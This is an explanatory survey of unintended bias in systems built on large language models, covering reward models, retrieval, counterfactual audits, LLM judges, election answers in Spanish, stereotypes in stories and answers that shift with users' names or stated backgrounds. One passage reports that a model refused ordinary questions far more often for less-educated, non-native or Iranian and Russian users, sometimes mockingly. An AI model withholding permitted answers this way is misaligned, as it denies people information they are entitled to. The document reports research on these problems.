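# Unintended bias in systems built on large language models: languages, users, products and LLM judges

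## How a language model can treat people differently without anyone intending it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies build these models into chat assistants, search tools, shopping advisers and software that sorts job applications. These systems often answer differently depending on the language of the question, hints about who is asking, or whose product is being discussed, even though nobody intended them to.

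In software that sorts job applications, a *developer*, such as OpenAI or Meta, trains the language model. An *operator* builds the screening service on that model and runs it, often without having trained anything. The *user* is the recruiter who types in a request. The system judges the applicant, who usually sees neither the request nor the answer, and so cannot notice an odd reply and ask again as the user of a chat assistant can.

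### From training text to answer

The developer first trains the model on text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token becomes more probable. This step does not distinguish facts from habits of speech. If most texts about nurses use "she", the model becomes more likely to continue with "she". The mix of texts also affects what the model learns. English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish for 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Common Crawl, whose copies of the web are used in many training sets, started a project in December 2024 to address its overrepresentation of English.

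After this step, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* fixes that. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses those choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers, and then adjusts the first model until its answers score highly. The first model therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model happens to score highly.

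Reward models score answers partly on features that have little to do with quality, such as dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests with paired answers, first in mainstream American English and then after a rule-based translation into African American Language. After translation, the models' agreement with the recorded preferences fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores. Clumsy translation may explain part of that penalty, because on a separate set of human-written pairs, only six of the 17 scored the mainstream version higher.

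Better raters would not remove every slant, because a reward model is built from an ordinary language model and can inherit its biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how reward models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Google's Gemma favored words like "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words like "freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical ratings, and they also found it in the underlying models before any post-training.

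The *system prompt* comes next. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. The developer may have put its own instructions before the operator's, and neither party necessarily sees what the other wrote. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models demographic details about an audience, covering 50 groups, and put the same details sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The models described groups in more biased terms, measured by sentiment, when the details were in the system prompt. So an operator who writes "you are talking to retired people" only to set the tone may also change how the model describes retired people.

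Developers also use the system prompt to fix problems in a model's behavior. In 2026 Anthropic found weaknesses in how its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed them largely by updating the system prompt of its own chat service, and planned to train the fix into later models. An operator who builds on the same model with a different system prompt does not automatically get this correction. Operators can also add an *anti-bias instruction*, which tells the model to ignore race, gender, language or style, but such instructions have failed in résumé screening.

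Many operators also connect the model to a collection of documents. Software called a retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, finds the documents whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. Either the search or the documents can introduce bias.

- **The search.** An extra word moves the question's numbers, so a demographic detail can bring up different documents. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added such details to texts that three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) had to label as positive, negative or neutral. Up to a third of their consistency checks failed, most often after racial cues.
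- **The documents.** Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, asked questions with no answer in the text, such as which of two latecomers, a man and a woman, was the secretary. They subtracted the share of answers that went against the stereotype from the share that followed it. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the result was −0.45 points without documents, and 12.21 once the retriever supplied ten stereotyped sentences. When the text did contain the answer, the documents hardly mattered for this model. The researchers stocked the collection with stereotypes on purpose, so an ordinary company archive should do less damage.

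Finally, details of the user's message other than the request can affect the answer. The model also predicts from the message's language and spelling, a signature or a passing mention of a mosque. Such cues tend to appear in different kinds of conversation in the training text, so they can change the answer even when the request is the same.

### What counts as bias

People use the word "bias" for problems that need different evidence and different remedies. A system may be less accurate for some groups. One example, from the UK government's guidance *LLM Bias*, is speech recognition that makes more errors with Black speakers. To find those errors, a tester has to know what the speakers actually said. A system may also treat equal cases differently, as when two résumés that are identical except for the name get different verdicts. A tester can detect this by comparing the two outputs, without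 knowing which verdict is correct.

Systems built on language models are often supposed to adapt to the user. They should answer a Spanish question in Spanish and cite Mexican labor law to someone who works in Mexico. From here on, *bias* means a systematic difference in output that the task does not justify. "Systematic" rules out noise, since many systems pick at random among likely words and can answer the same question differently on two runs.

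The phrase "does not justify" is the harder part of the definition to apply. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model treats all groups alike. US law sometimes treats groups differently. Conscription applies to men only, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignores these differences is wrong about the law. To call a measured gap between groups bias, one therefore has to argue that the task does not justify it. That argument is short for a name on a résumé but may be longer for medical advice to men and women.

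### The counterfactual test

Most of the evidence on unequal treatment comes from *counterfactual tests*, which change a single cue, keep everything else fixed, and compare the outputs. The largest so far is in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), which swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in otherwise identical sentences.

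1. **Write sentences that settle the answer by themselves.** One describes a country, "X", whose funding claims fell apart when partners asked for proof. The right label is "not credible", whoever X is. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write roughly 1,000 such templates for each task.
2. **Fill in the names.** They used 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies.
3. **Record how strongly the model leans toward each label.** Each label has a weight, here 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible". The score is the average weight under the model's own probabilities: s = Σ (weight of label × probability of label).
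4. **Compare each name with all the others in the same sentence.** Subtract the mean score μ across names and divide by their standard deviation σ: δ = (s − μ) / σ. Averaging δ over all templates gives the bias score for that name.

In an invented example, the model gives "credible" a 12% chance when X is Sweden and 5% when X is Algeria, so the scores are 1.12 and 1.05. If the mean over all countries is 1.08 and the standard deviation is 0.04, Sweden's standardized score is +1.0 and Algeria's is −0.75. The model's most likely label is still "not credible" for both countries. The score shows which way a country's name shifts the model's probabilities, but not how often it changes a decision.

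The researchers filled about 12,300 templates with every name of the matching type, which produced almost 10 million sentences. They ran these through 16 models in three languages with four wordings of the instructions, for a total of about 1.9 billion data points. Western industrialized countries averaged +0.28 and the Global South −0.05. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Left-wing and centrist politicians scored above right-wing ones. These patterns also appeared in models without post-training, which suggests that the training text is a source. All 16 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and were released between December 2023 and April 2025. None was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

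The researchers tested whether sentences generated by GPT-5.1 produce the same biases as real-world sentences. They took four existing collections of news text, tweets, financial news and fact-checked claims, masked the names, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite passages that gave away too much. They then generated artificial sentences for the same tasks and computed every name's score on both kinds of sentence. For Llama 3 70B without post-training, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. The lowest correlation in the comparison was 0.57, for Aya 32B on the English fact-checking data.

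That is good support for the method, but the real texts concerned politicians, parties, companies and news sources, so the country scores have not been checked this way. The assumption that the sentence alone determines the answer is also less secure for the country tasks. In one, the model grades a humanitarian emergency as low, moderate, high or critical after blocked aid and mass displacement, and a careful human reader might grade that differently for Switzerland and for Syria.

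These tests need large samples to distinguish bias from chance. In an invented example, a tester sends a screening system 1,000 applications from each of two equally qualified groups. The system invites 50% of one group and 44% of the other, a gap of 6 percentage points. The 95% interval, the range of true gaps that fits the data reasonably well, runs from roughly 2 to 10 points. With 100 applications per group, the same rates would give an interval from about −8 to +20 points, which is consistent with a large bias, no bias, or a bias in the other direction. If the gap were 1 point, the tester would need about 19,000 applications per group for the interval to exclude zero.

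Using the same résumés twice, with only the name changed, measures the gap much more precisely. If 80 of the 1,000 résumés lose their invitation when the name changes and 20 gain one, the gap is still 6 points. But the 900 résumés with unchanged results no longer add noise, so the interval narrows to about 4 to 8 points.

In very large tests, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore averaged all results for each company name before testing, so that 1,200 companies counted as 1,200 observations rather than hundreds of millions. They also reported Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in units of their spread. Values under 0.2 count as negligible and values above 0.8 as large. The gap between Western countries and the Global South was large, with a d of 1.94. Newer Qwen models showed more bias than older ones of the same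 size, and the difference was statistically significant, but its d of 0.05 is too small to deserve much attention.

### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores, ranks or chooses between items, such as other models' answers or people's work. The main difference from a reward model is that an LLM judge is usually a general-purpose model with written grading instructions. Developers use LLM judges to compare models and to choose examples for post-training, so a judge's bias can carry over to models trained on those examples.

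*Pointwise* judging means scoring one item alone, and *pairwise* judging means choosing the better of two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote losing answers in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with four Llama and Qwen models as judges. About 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with about 9% of pointwise ones. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and found that 55% of pairwise verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a contradiction as a tie. However, pairwise judging tends to agree better with human judges, and pointwise scores are more easily manipulated by text designed to fool the judge, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge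 Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gives each token a probability of one half on average (a geometric mean), and 4 if the average is one quarter. Awuni and colleagues found perplexities of about 2 for answers from a judge's own model family and about 4 for answers from other families. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human ones and found that most of the models favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. Perplexity may partly reflect something else that judges favor, such as a conventional style. If perplexity itself is the cause, judges could also give lower marks to people whose writing is unlike most of the training data.

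## Election questions and stories in different languages

In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots in English and Spanish how to vote in ten US states. Voting rules don't depend on the voter's language, so systematically worse answers in Spanish would be bias. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 71% of the English answers to ordinary voting questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers.

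For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims about topics like noncitizen voting. They put all 20 questions for each of ten states to six models in two languages, which produced 2,400 answers. These were the models that free users got at the time, and all of them could search the web.

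To grade answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote reference answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes to the law. A language model compared each chatbot answer with the reference and flagged possible faults. Seven analysts then graded the answers as complete, incomplete, outdated or wrong. "Incomplete" meant that the core of the answer was right but a voter who followed it could still fail, for instance by missing a deadline. Language models used as judges can score languages differently, so it helps that the analysts returned to the questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most and compared 300 answers side by side.

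In the ISD study, 71% of English answers were complete, compared with 55% of Spanish answers. This is a drop of 16 percentage points, or about 23% relative to the English level, though the study's summary describes it as a decline of "16 percent". One later passage gives the gap as 14 points, which does not match the study's totals. All six models did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts.

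| Model | Complete answers in English | Drop in Spanish, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

Gemini was almost as good as GPT-5.5 in English but lost about three times as much in Spanish, so an operator cannot infer a model's Spanish performance from its English performance. The differences between models are less certain than the overall gap, because the researchers asked each question only once. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the overall gap runs from about 12 to 20 points. GPT-5.5 answered only 150 ordinary questions per language, and the interval for its 7-point gap runs from about −1 to 15, so it may have no gap at all.

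Of the 16-point decline, 10 points came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The other 6 points came from outdated or wrong answers, which rose from 12% to 18%. The Spanish answers omitted more even though they were about as long as the English ones. Literal translation made some answers worse by confusing polling places with county election offices. One of the largest gaps was on the question "Can I vote by mail?", where 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 points fewer than in English.

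The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared with the leading questions. The models rejected the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and Muse Spark rejected it more often in Spanish. The researchers chose well-known controversies, and journalists have debunked the false claims about them many times. The result might be different for a new local rumor.

The absolute scores may not match what voters see. The researchers accessed five of the six models through the developers' APIs, which may not include the system prompts and election safeguards of the consumer apps. They also chose states with recent rule changes, where errors are more likely. Both choices applied equally to English and Spanish, so they affect the comparison between the languages less.

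### Stereotypes in stories

Unlike a question about voting rules, a story has no correct answer, so bias can only be seen across many stories. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.

1. **Fix one trait.** Each request gave the main character a single attribute, such as a low income or a religion, and a situation, such as a job interview. There were 79 attributes and 36 situations, which makes 2,844 stories per model and language. Native speakers translated the requests.
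2. **Read off the other traits.** Three language models extracted the character's age, education, job, origin and so on from each story.
3. **Look for traits that occur together too often.** The main measure is the lift, P(b | a) / P(b), where a is the trait in the request and b is one the model added. If 30% of low-income characters have little schooling but only 10% of all characters do, the lift is 3. In the main analysis the researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2.
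4. **Ask people which pairs are harmful.** A panel of 247 people in the UK rated whether each pair reinforces a harmful stereotype. A pair counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

This produced 1,580 associations. Most were harmless, such as old people being retired, but every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance. Models ranked higher on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, produced slightly more harmful associations, although the correlation was borderline significant.

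The language of the request affected which stereotypes appeared. In about half of cases, a model that produced a harmful association did so in only one or two of the ten languages. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Stories linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that the models associate with developing countries. Other stereotypes, such as women in administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

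One reason is that the models set their stories in different places. In Hindi, 84% of characters with an identifiable origin came from South Asia, and in Portuguese 80% came from Latin America. This is a reasonable adaptation to the reader. The researchers also tested whether harmful associations varied by language. For each language, they listed majority groups and protected minorities in the places where the models set their stories, then compared how often harmful associations about those groups appeared in that language and in the others. Where the differences were significant, models mostly produced fewer harmful associations about the local majority and more about local minorities.

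Christians were an exception. Harmful associations about them were more common in the seven languages where they are the majority. The researchers think the word "Christian" leads to a different kind of character in each language. In English the character is often a working-class Latin American, and is then given the stereotypes about that group.

The study probably overstates how specific the stereotypes are to each language. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute in each language, so an association that exists in two languages can easily be statistically significant in only one. The study probably also undercounts harmful associations outside English, because a British panel may not recognize a stereotype that is offensive in India or Ukraine.

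### Debates in high- and low-resource languages

The ten languages in the story study all have a fair amount of text online. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) also included *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text available for training. Their benchmark, DebateBias-8K, has 1,200 requests in each of seven languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. They gave each request three times to each of four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 70B), which produced 100,800 debates in total.

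Each request told the model to write a debate between an expert from a "modern group" and one from a "stereotyped group", and to pick both groups from a list: Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. Any model that complied had to stereotype one of these groups, so the results show which groups models choose when told to stereotype, not how often they do so without being told to.

In English debates about terrorism, the models gave Arabs the stereotyped role between 89% and 99.5% of the time, compared with 20% if they had chosen at random. In debates about economic development, GPT-4o gave Africans the stereotyped role in 58% of English debates and 77% of Nigerian Pidgin debates. DeepSeek's share rose from 40% to 72%.

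The data from Saeed and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that bias grows sharply in lower-resource languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku cast Africans as the stereotyped group in just 7% of its Pidgin debates about development. In debates about terrorism, the figures for Arabs were already so high in English that they could hardly rise. GPT-4o portrayed Africans more flatteringly in Swahili debates about terrorism than in English ones, giving them the *modern* role 65% of the time, up from 3%.

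The models seem to choose whichever group they associate with the language, sometimes for the good role and sometimes for the bad one. The Hindi results also fit this pattern. Llama 3 chose Arabs as the stereotyped group in 95% of English debates about religion, but chose Indians in 62% of the Hindi ones. The stories show a similar pattern, but GPT-4 translated the requests for the debates, so some of the differences may come from the translation.

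### Ratings of world leaders

Prompt language can also change how favorably a model rates a politician. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested this from March 3 to 5, 2025, and published the results in a Harvard journal. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked models to rate countries and leaders from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). Four models took the survey in English. Only DeepSeek and GPT-4o also took it in Chinese, in both the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. (One passage calls the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini.)

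On a five-point scale, DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping 1.5 points higher in simplified Chinese than in English, and 1.0 point higher in traditional Chinese. It rated Joe Biden 1.0 point lower in both. GPT-4o's ratings changed much less. It rated Xi 0.2 points lower in simplified Chinese and 0.3 lower in traditional Chinese, and it rated Biden, Donald Trump and the United States about 0.3 points lower in simplified Chinese.

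So using Chinese does not make every model more favorable to China's leader. The language also seems to matter more for particular people than for countries. According to the article's text, DeepSeek's ratings of almost all countries change with the language, but the table of pairwise comparisons shows differences of exactly zero for China, Taiwan, Russia and the United States.

Chang and colleagues discuss two possible causes. DeepSeek's Chinese training text may contain more praise of Xi, or the developer may have trained the model to be careful about him. Some evidence supports the second. When the researchers asked for a rating with reasons, DeepSeek's written reasoning included a description of the subject as highly sensitive and a reference to avoiding comment on domestic policy. Both causes could operate at once, and researchers cannot separate them using ratings alone.

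### Why the answers differ

Models learn most from the languages with the most text. Llama 3 covers 176 languages, but only a little over 5% of its training text was non-English, according to the overview by Saeed and colleagues. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models recall a fact better the more often its subject appears in the training text, and that rare subjects remain difficult even for large models. Spanish text is plentiful overall, but probably far less so on signature deadlines in Arizona.

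The amount of text in a language does not explain the stereotypes as well. Le Jeune and colleagues compared the number of distinct harmful associations in each language with its share of web pages in Common Crawl and found no significant relationship. Italian had 171 and Dutch 170, while Arabic had 157 and English 150. With only ten languages, the test could miss a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that less text means more stereotypes. The content of the text probably matters more than the amount.

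The same meaning can take more tokens in some languages than in others. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer's developer builds this vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. Common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in the sample, or in scripts the vocabulary barely covers, break into many short pieces.

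In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured the token premium of 20 African languages, which is a language's number of tokens per word divided by the number for English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88. It reached 7.4 for Amharic, which has its own script, and 8.9 for N'Ko, a script for Bambara and related languages. Because developers charge by the token and limit how many a model can read at once, a higher premium makes a service slower and more expensive and leaves less room for the conversation. The premium only approximates the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, which is how Somide interprets it. A single Zulu word can express what takes several words in English, so counting tokens per word exaggerates the cost for Zulu.

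*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing whole translated sentences. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Languages in Latin script mostly had low premiums, even those with few speakers, and the premium for Tamasheq, a Berber language, fell steeply when the researchers wrote it in Latin letters. But script does not fully explain the premium, because Yoruba, which also uses Latin script, had the highest premium of the languages tested with GPT-4o's tokenizer in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026).

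It is less clear that extra tokens make answers worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that ten models were less accurate in languages with more tokens per word. But these languages also tend to have little training text, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two lowers accuracy. Any effect should be small for Spanish, because European languages close to English need only up to about 50% more tokens, according to earlier measurements summarized in *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026). Although extra tokens explain differences in cost and speed well, they are a weak explanation for the gap in the election answers.

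A model can know a fact and still fail to produce it when the question comes in a different language. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave wrong answers in Hebrew to questions it had answered correctly in Hindi. Asking in English does not always help. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes a model that answers a question about local facts correctly in the original language but gives a plausible, wrong answer to the English translation.

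A model that has stored a fact may still get it wrong in Hebrew for two reasons, which call for different remedies. It may have stored the fact in a form it can't retrieve when asked in Hebrew, in which case it should make the same kinds of mistakes each time. Or it may be able to retrieve the fact but be less sure of it in Hebrew, so that its answers vary around the right one. A tester can tell which by asking the same question many times. If the answers vary, an operator can improve them by taking the most common one. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, asking again won't help, and the model needs a document containing the fact or a translation of the question.

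Tests of this kind cannot show whether a model that answers correctly in both languages carried the fact over from one to the other or read it in both. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* therefore removed chosen facts from the training data, so that the model could not have read them in the language being tested. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that even the best models have trouble retrieving facts in a language other than the one in which they were expressed.

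The election study offers some indirect evidence that the models learned US voting rules mostly in English. When a chatbot cited no source, and so probably answered from memory, only a third of its answers to ordinary questions were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The comparison is rough, because the questions that a model answers without searching may differ from the rest.

**Different sources on the web.** A search tool can find different pages when a question is asked in Spanish instead of English. For ordinary questions, de la Fuente and colleagues found about the same mix of government, nonprofit and commercial sources in both languages. The information can still differ, because a government page in English and an outdated one in Spanish count as the same type of source.

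The leading questions did produce a difference, with about 3% of the English answers citing no sources, compared with one in six Spanish answers. Muse Spark also cited news media less in Spanish (25% of its citations, down from 36% in English) and social media more (23%, up from 17%). An operator can address these differences in sourcing without retraining the model, by requiring a search for every factual question and supplying current documents.

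Many researchers suspect that developers teach models to avoid harmful answers mainly with English examples, and that this training carries over poorly to other languages. Saeed and colleagues explain their results this way but did not test the explanation. A proper test would give one copy of a model English safety training and another copy multilingual safety training, then compare their answers in each language.

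The other studies give this explanation only limited support. If English safety training carried over badly, models should produce more harmful stereotypes in languages with less text, but Le Jeune and colleagues found no such trend. The election chatbots also rejected false claims almost as reliably in Spanish as in English. Spanish is an easy case, though, and neither study included a low-resource language. One finding does suggest that safety training has focused on certain topics, perhaps those that English-language fairness research has studied most. When the 23 models rated the associations themselves, they judged gender stereotypes more harmful than the British panel did, and stereotypes about income, education and religion less harmful.

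### Which gaps have narrowed

The clearest improvement is in tokenizers. Across the African languages that Somide measured, the mean premium fell from 3.31 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 2.38 with Gemma 4's, the best one available. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* reports a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of the open-weight models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. An operator who switches from a commercial model to a free one to save money could therefore lose part of the saving to extra tokens. No tokenizer in either study has eliminated the premium.

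Election answers have probably become more accurate in both languages, but the gap remains. Before the US election of November 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* tested five leading models on the same 25 questions in both languages and found inaccurate information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. In 2026, the ISD study found that 18% of Spanish answers and 12% of English ones were outdated or wrong, and that many more of the Spanish answers were incomplete. The two tests used different questions, models and grading rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The gap was small for GPT-5.5 but larger for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is from the same period, so a better model does not automatically have a small gap.

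Stereotypes show no sign of fading as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 gets 99.7% on BBQ, a standard test that asks models questions about social groups, yet it still wrote harmful associations into its stories. When Le Jeune and colleagues told the models not to rely on stereotypes, the number of harmful associations in a smaller test fell from 94 to 81, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" left the number at 94.

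The newest models tested for the debates and the ratings of world leaders are from 2024 and early 2025. Newer versions may behave differently, so an operator serving users in several languages would have to repeat the tests on the model it runs.

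## The same question from users with different names, backgrounds and ways of writing

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question in the same language can also get different answers. The service may have stored the user's name, the user may have mentioned a degree or a country of birth, and the wording of a message often reveals something about the writer's age, gender or region. In tests, swapping names has changed very little, but statements about education or origin have made answers less accurate. In one experiment where names had no measurable effect, wording changed the style of the replies.

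### Names

ChatGPT can remember a user's name from one conversation to the next. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024, also published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues used this feature to run a counterfactual test of OpenAI's own product. They took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They left out the rest of each conversation because a different first reply could have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

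Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so the researchers needed a way to decide which differences between replies are harmful.

1. **Generate a pair of replies.** The same message gets one reply for a user called John and another for a user called Mary.
2. **Look for a stereotype.** GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, compares the replies without knowing the names and flags pairs that would reinforce a harmful stereotype. An example would be advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.
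3. **Subtract the reverse cases.** Replies vary at random, so sometimes John gets the advice to become a nurse. The researchers subtracted the rate of these reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones. If, in an invented example, 0.5% of pairs follow the stereotype and 0.4% reverse it, the net rate is 0.1%.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1% for randomly chosen English messages. It also sorts messages into 66 common tasks, which together cover about a third of what people ask. The rate was highest for writing a story, where a model has the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on that task, while all the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The older models reached about 1% when rates were averaged over whole domains, such as employment.

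Replies showed no measurable difference in accuracy or clarity between users with different names. But users with female-sounding names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often, and the stories written for them more often had a female main character. Some users might like these differences, so it is debatable whether they count as bias.

On public conversations, human raters agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race. GPT-4o found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender in most domains, but the weaker agreement on race makes that result less certain.

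Post-training seems to be the main reason the rates are so low. Eloundou and colleagues compared four finished models with versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to produce highly scored answers. The earlier versions had roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the early version of GPT-4o-mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about adults and infants and a user named Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

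OpenAI tested its own product, used its own model as the judge, and drew on private conversations, so nobody else can repeat the study exactly. It published the system messages that tell the model a user's name, so outsiders can run the same kind of test on other conversations. The names were common in the US, and the messages were mostly in English. Replaying an identical message removes any difference in how men and women write, so the study can't detect bias that comes from wording.

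OpenAI has kept the test in its standard evaluations, and its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 again includes a section on first-person fairness.

### Stated backgrounds

A mention of leaving school early gives a model much clearer information about a user than a first name does. In research presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT put short biographies before factual questions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* describes the results for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all old models by the time of the conference.

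The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers topics where many people hold false beliefs, and SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. All three models were significantly less accurate on both sets for users with less education and for non-native speakers of English. Accuracy dropped most for users in both groups.

The user's country had a less consistent effect. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* reports that when the biographies described the same level of education, Claude 3 Opus was significantly less accurate for users from Iran than for users from the US, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 varied little by country. When the biographies described less education, all three models became less accurate for every country, and the drop was often steepest for foreign users.

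Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. The researchers read the model's refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and fewer than 1% of those to highly educated ones. Some refusals imitated broken English. The other two models had more even refusal rates, so the finding is mainly about one model from 2024.

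Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and history for less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, suggests that post-training may have encouraged the model to withhold information from users who might misunderstand it. The experiment shows that the model withheld answers but can't confirm this explanation.

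Newer models' scores still vary with the user's stated identity, though usually not by much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 8B. They added a sentence such as "I am a senior citizen" for each of 18 identities and measured how far a model's score for each identity was from its average over all 18. On four benchmarks of facts, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests, the average deviation was between 0.35 and 1.5 points for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was gpt-oss-20B on general-knowledge questions, at 4.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA varied most between levels of education, as in the MIT experiment.

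Larger differences appear when the right answer depends partly on the user. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders and gave them to Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B. They asked each question without a user biography and with 16 different biographies, which varied the user's race, gender and body size. Claude scored the safety of each reply.

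Biographies that openly mentioned an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points, which is justified because someone with an eating disorder needs different advice about dieting. But the scores also changed significantly with race and gender, and most of all with body size. The researchers think the models rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women, and so give other people less protection. The effect of body size is harder to judge than that of race, because being severely underweight is dangerous in itself and could justify some extra caution.

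Stating a user's gender can also matter more than implying it with a name. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reports that five models advised women to ask for lower salaries than men with identical qualifications. In a Stanford-led study, four models commented on 600 school essays and gave girls more praise and less constructive criticism than boys, according to Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* (2026). Both differences are in the advice itself, so a test of factual accuracy would miss them.

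### Questions after a real conversation

A model can pick up clues about who users are from what they have already written, even though most people don't describe themselves before asking a question. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested this with 8,011 real conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details.

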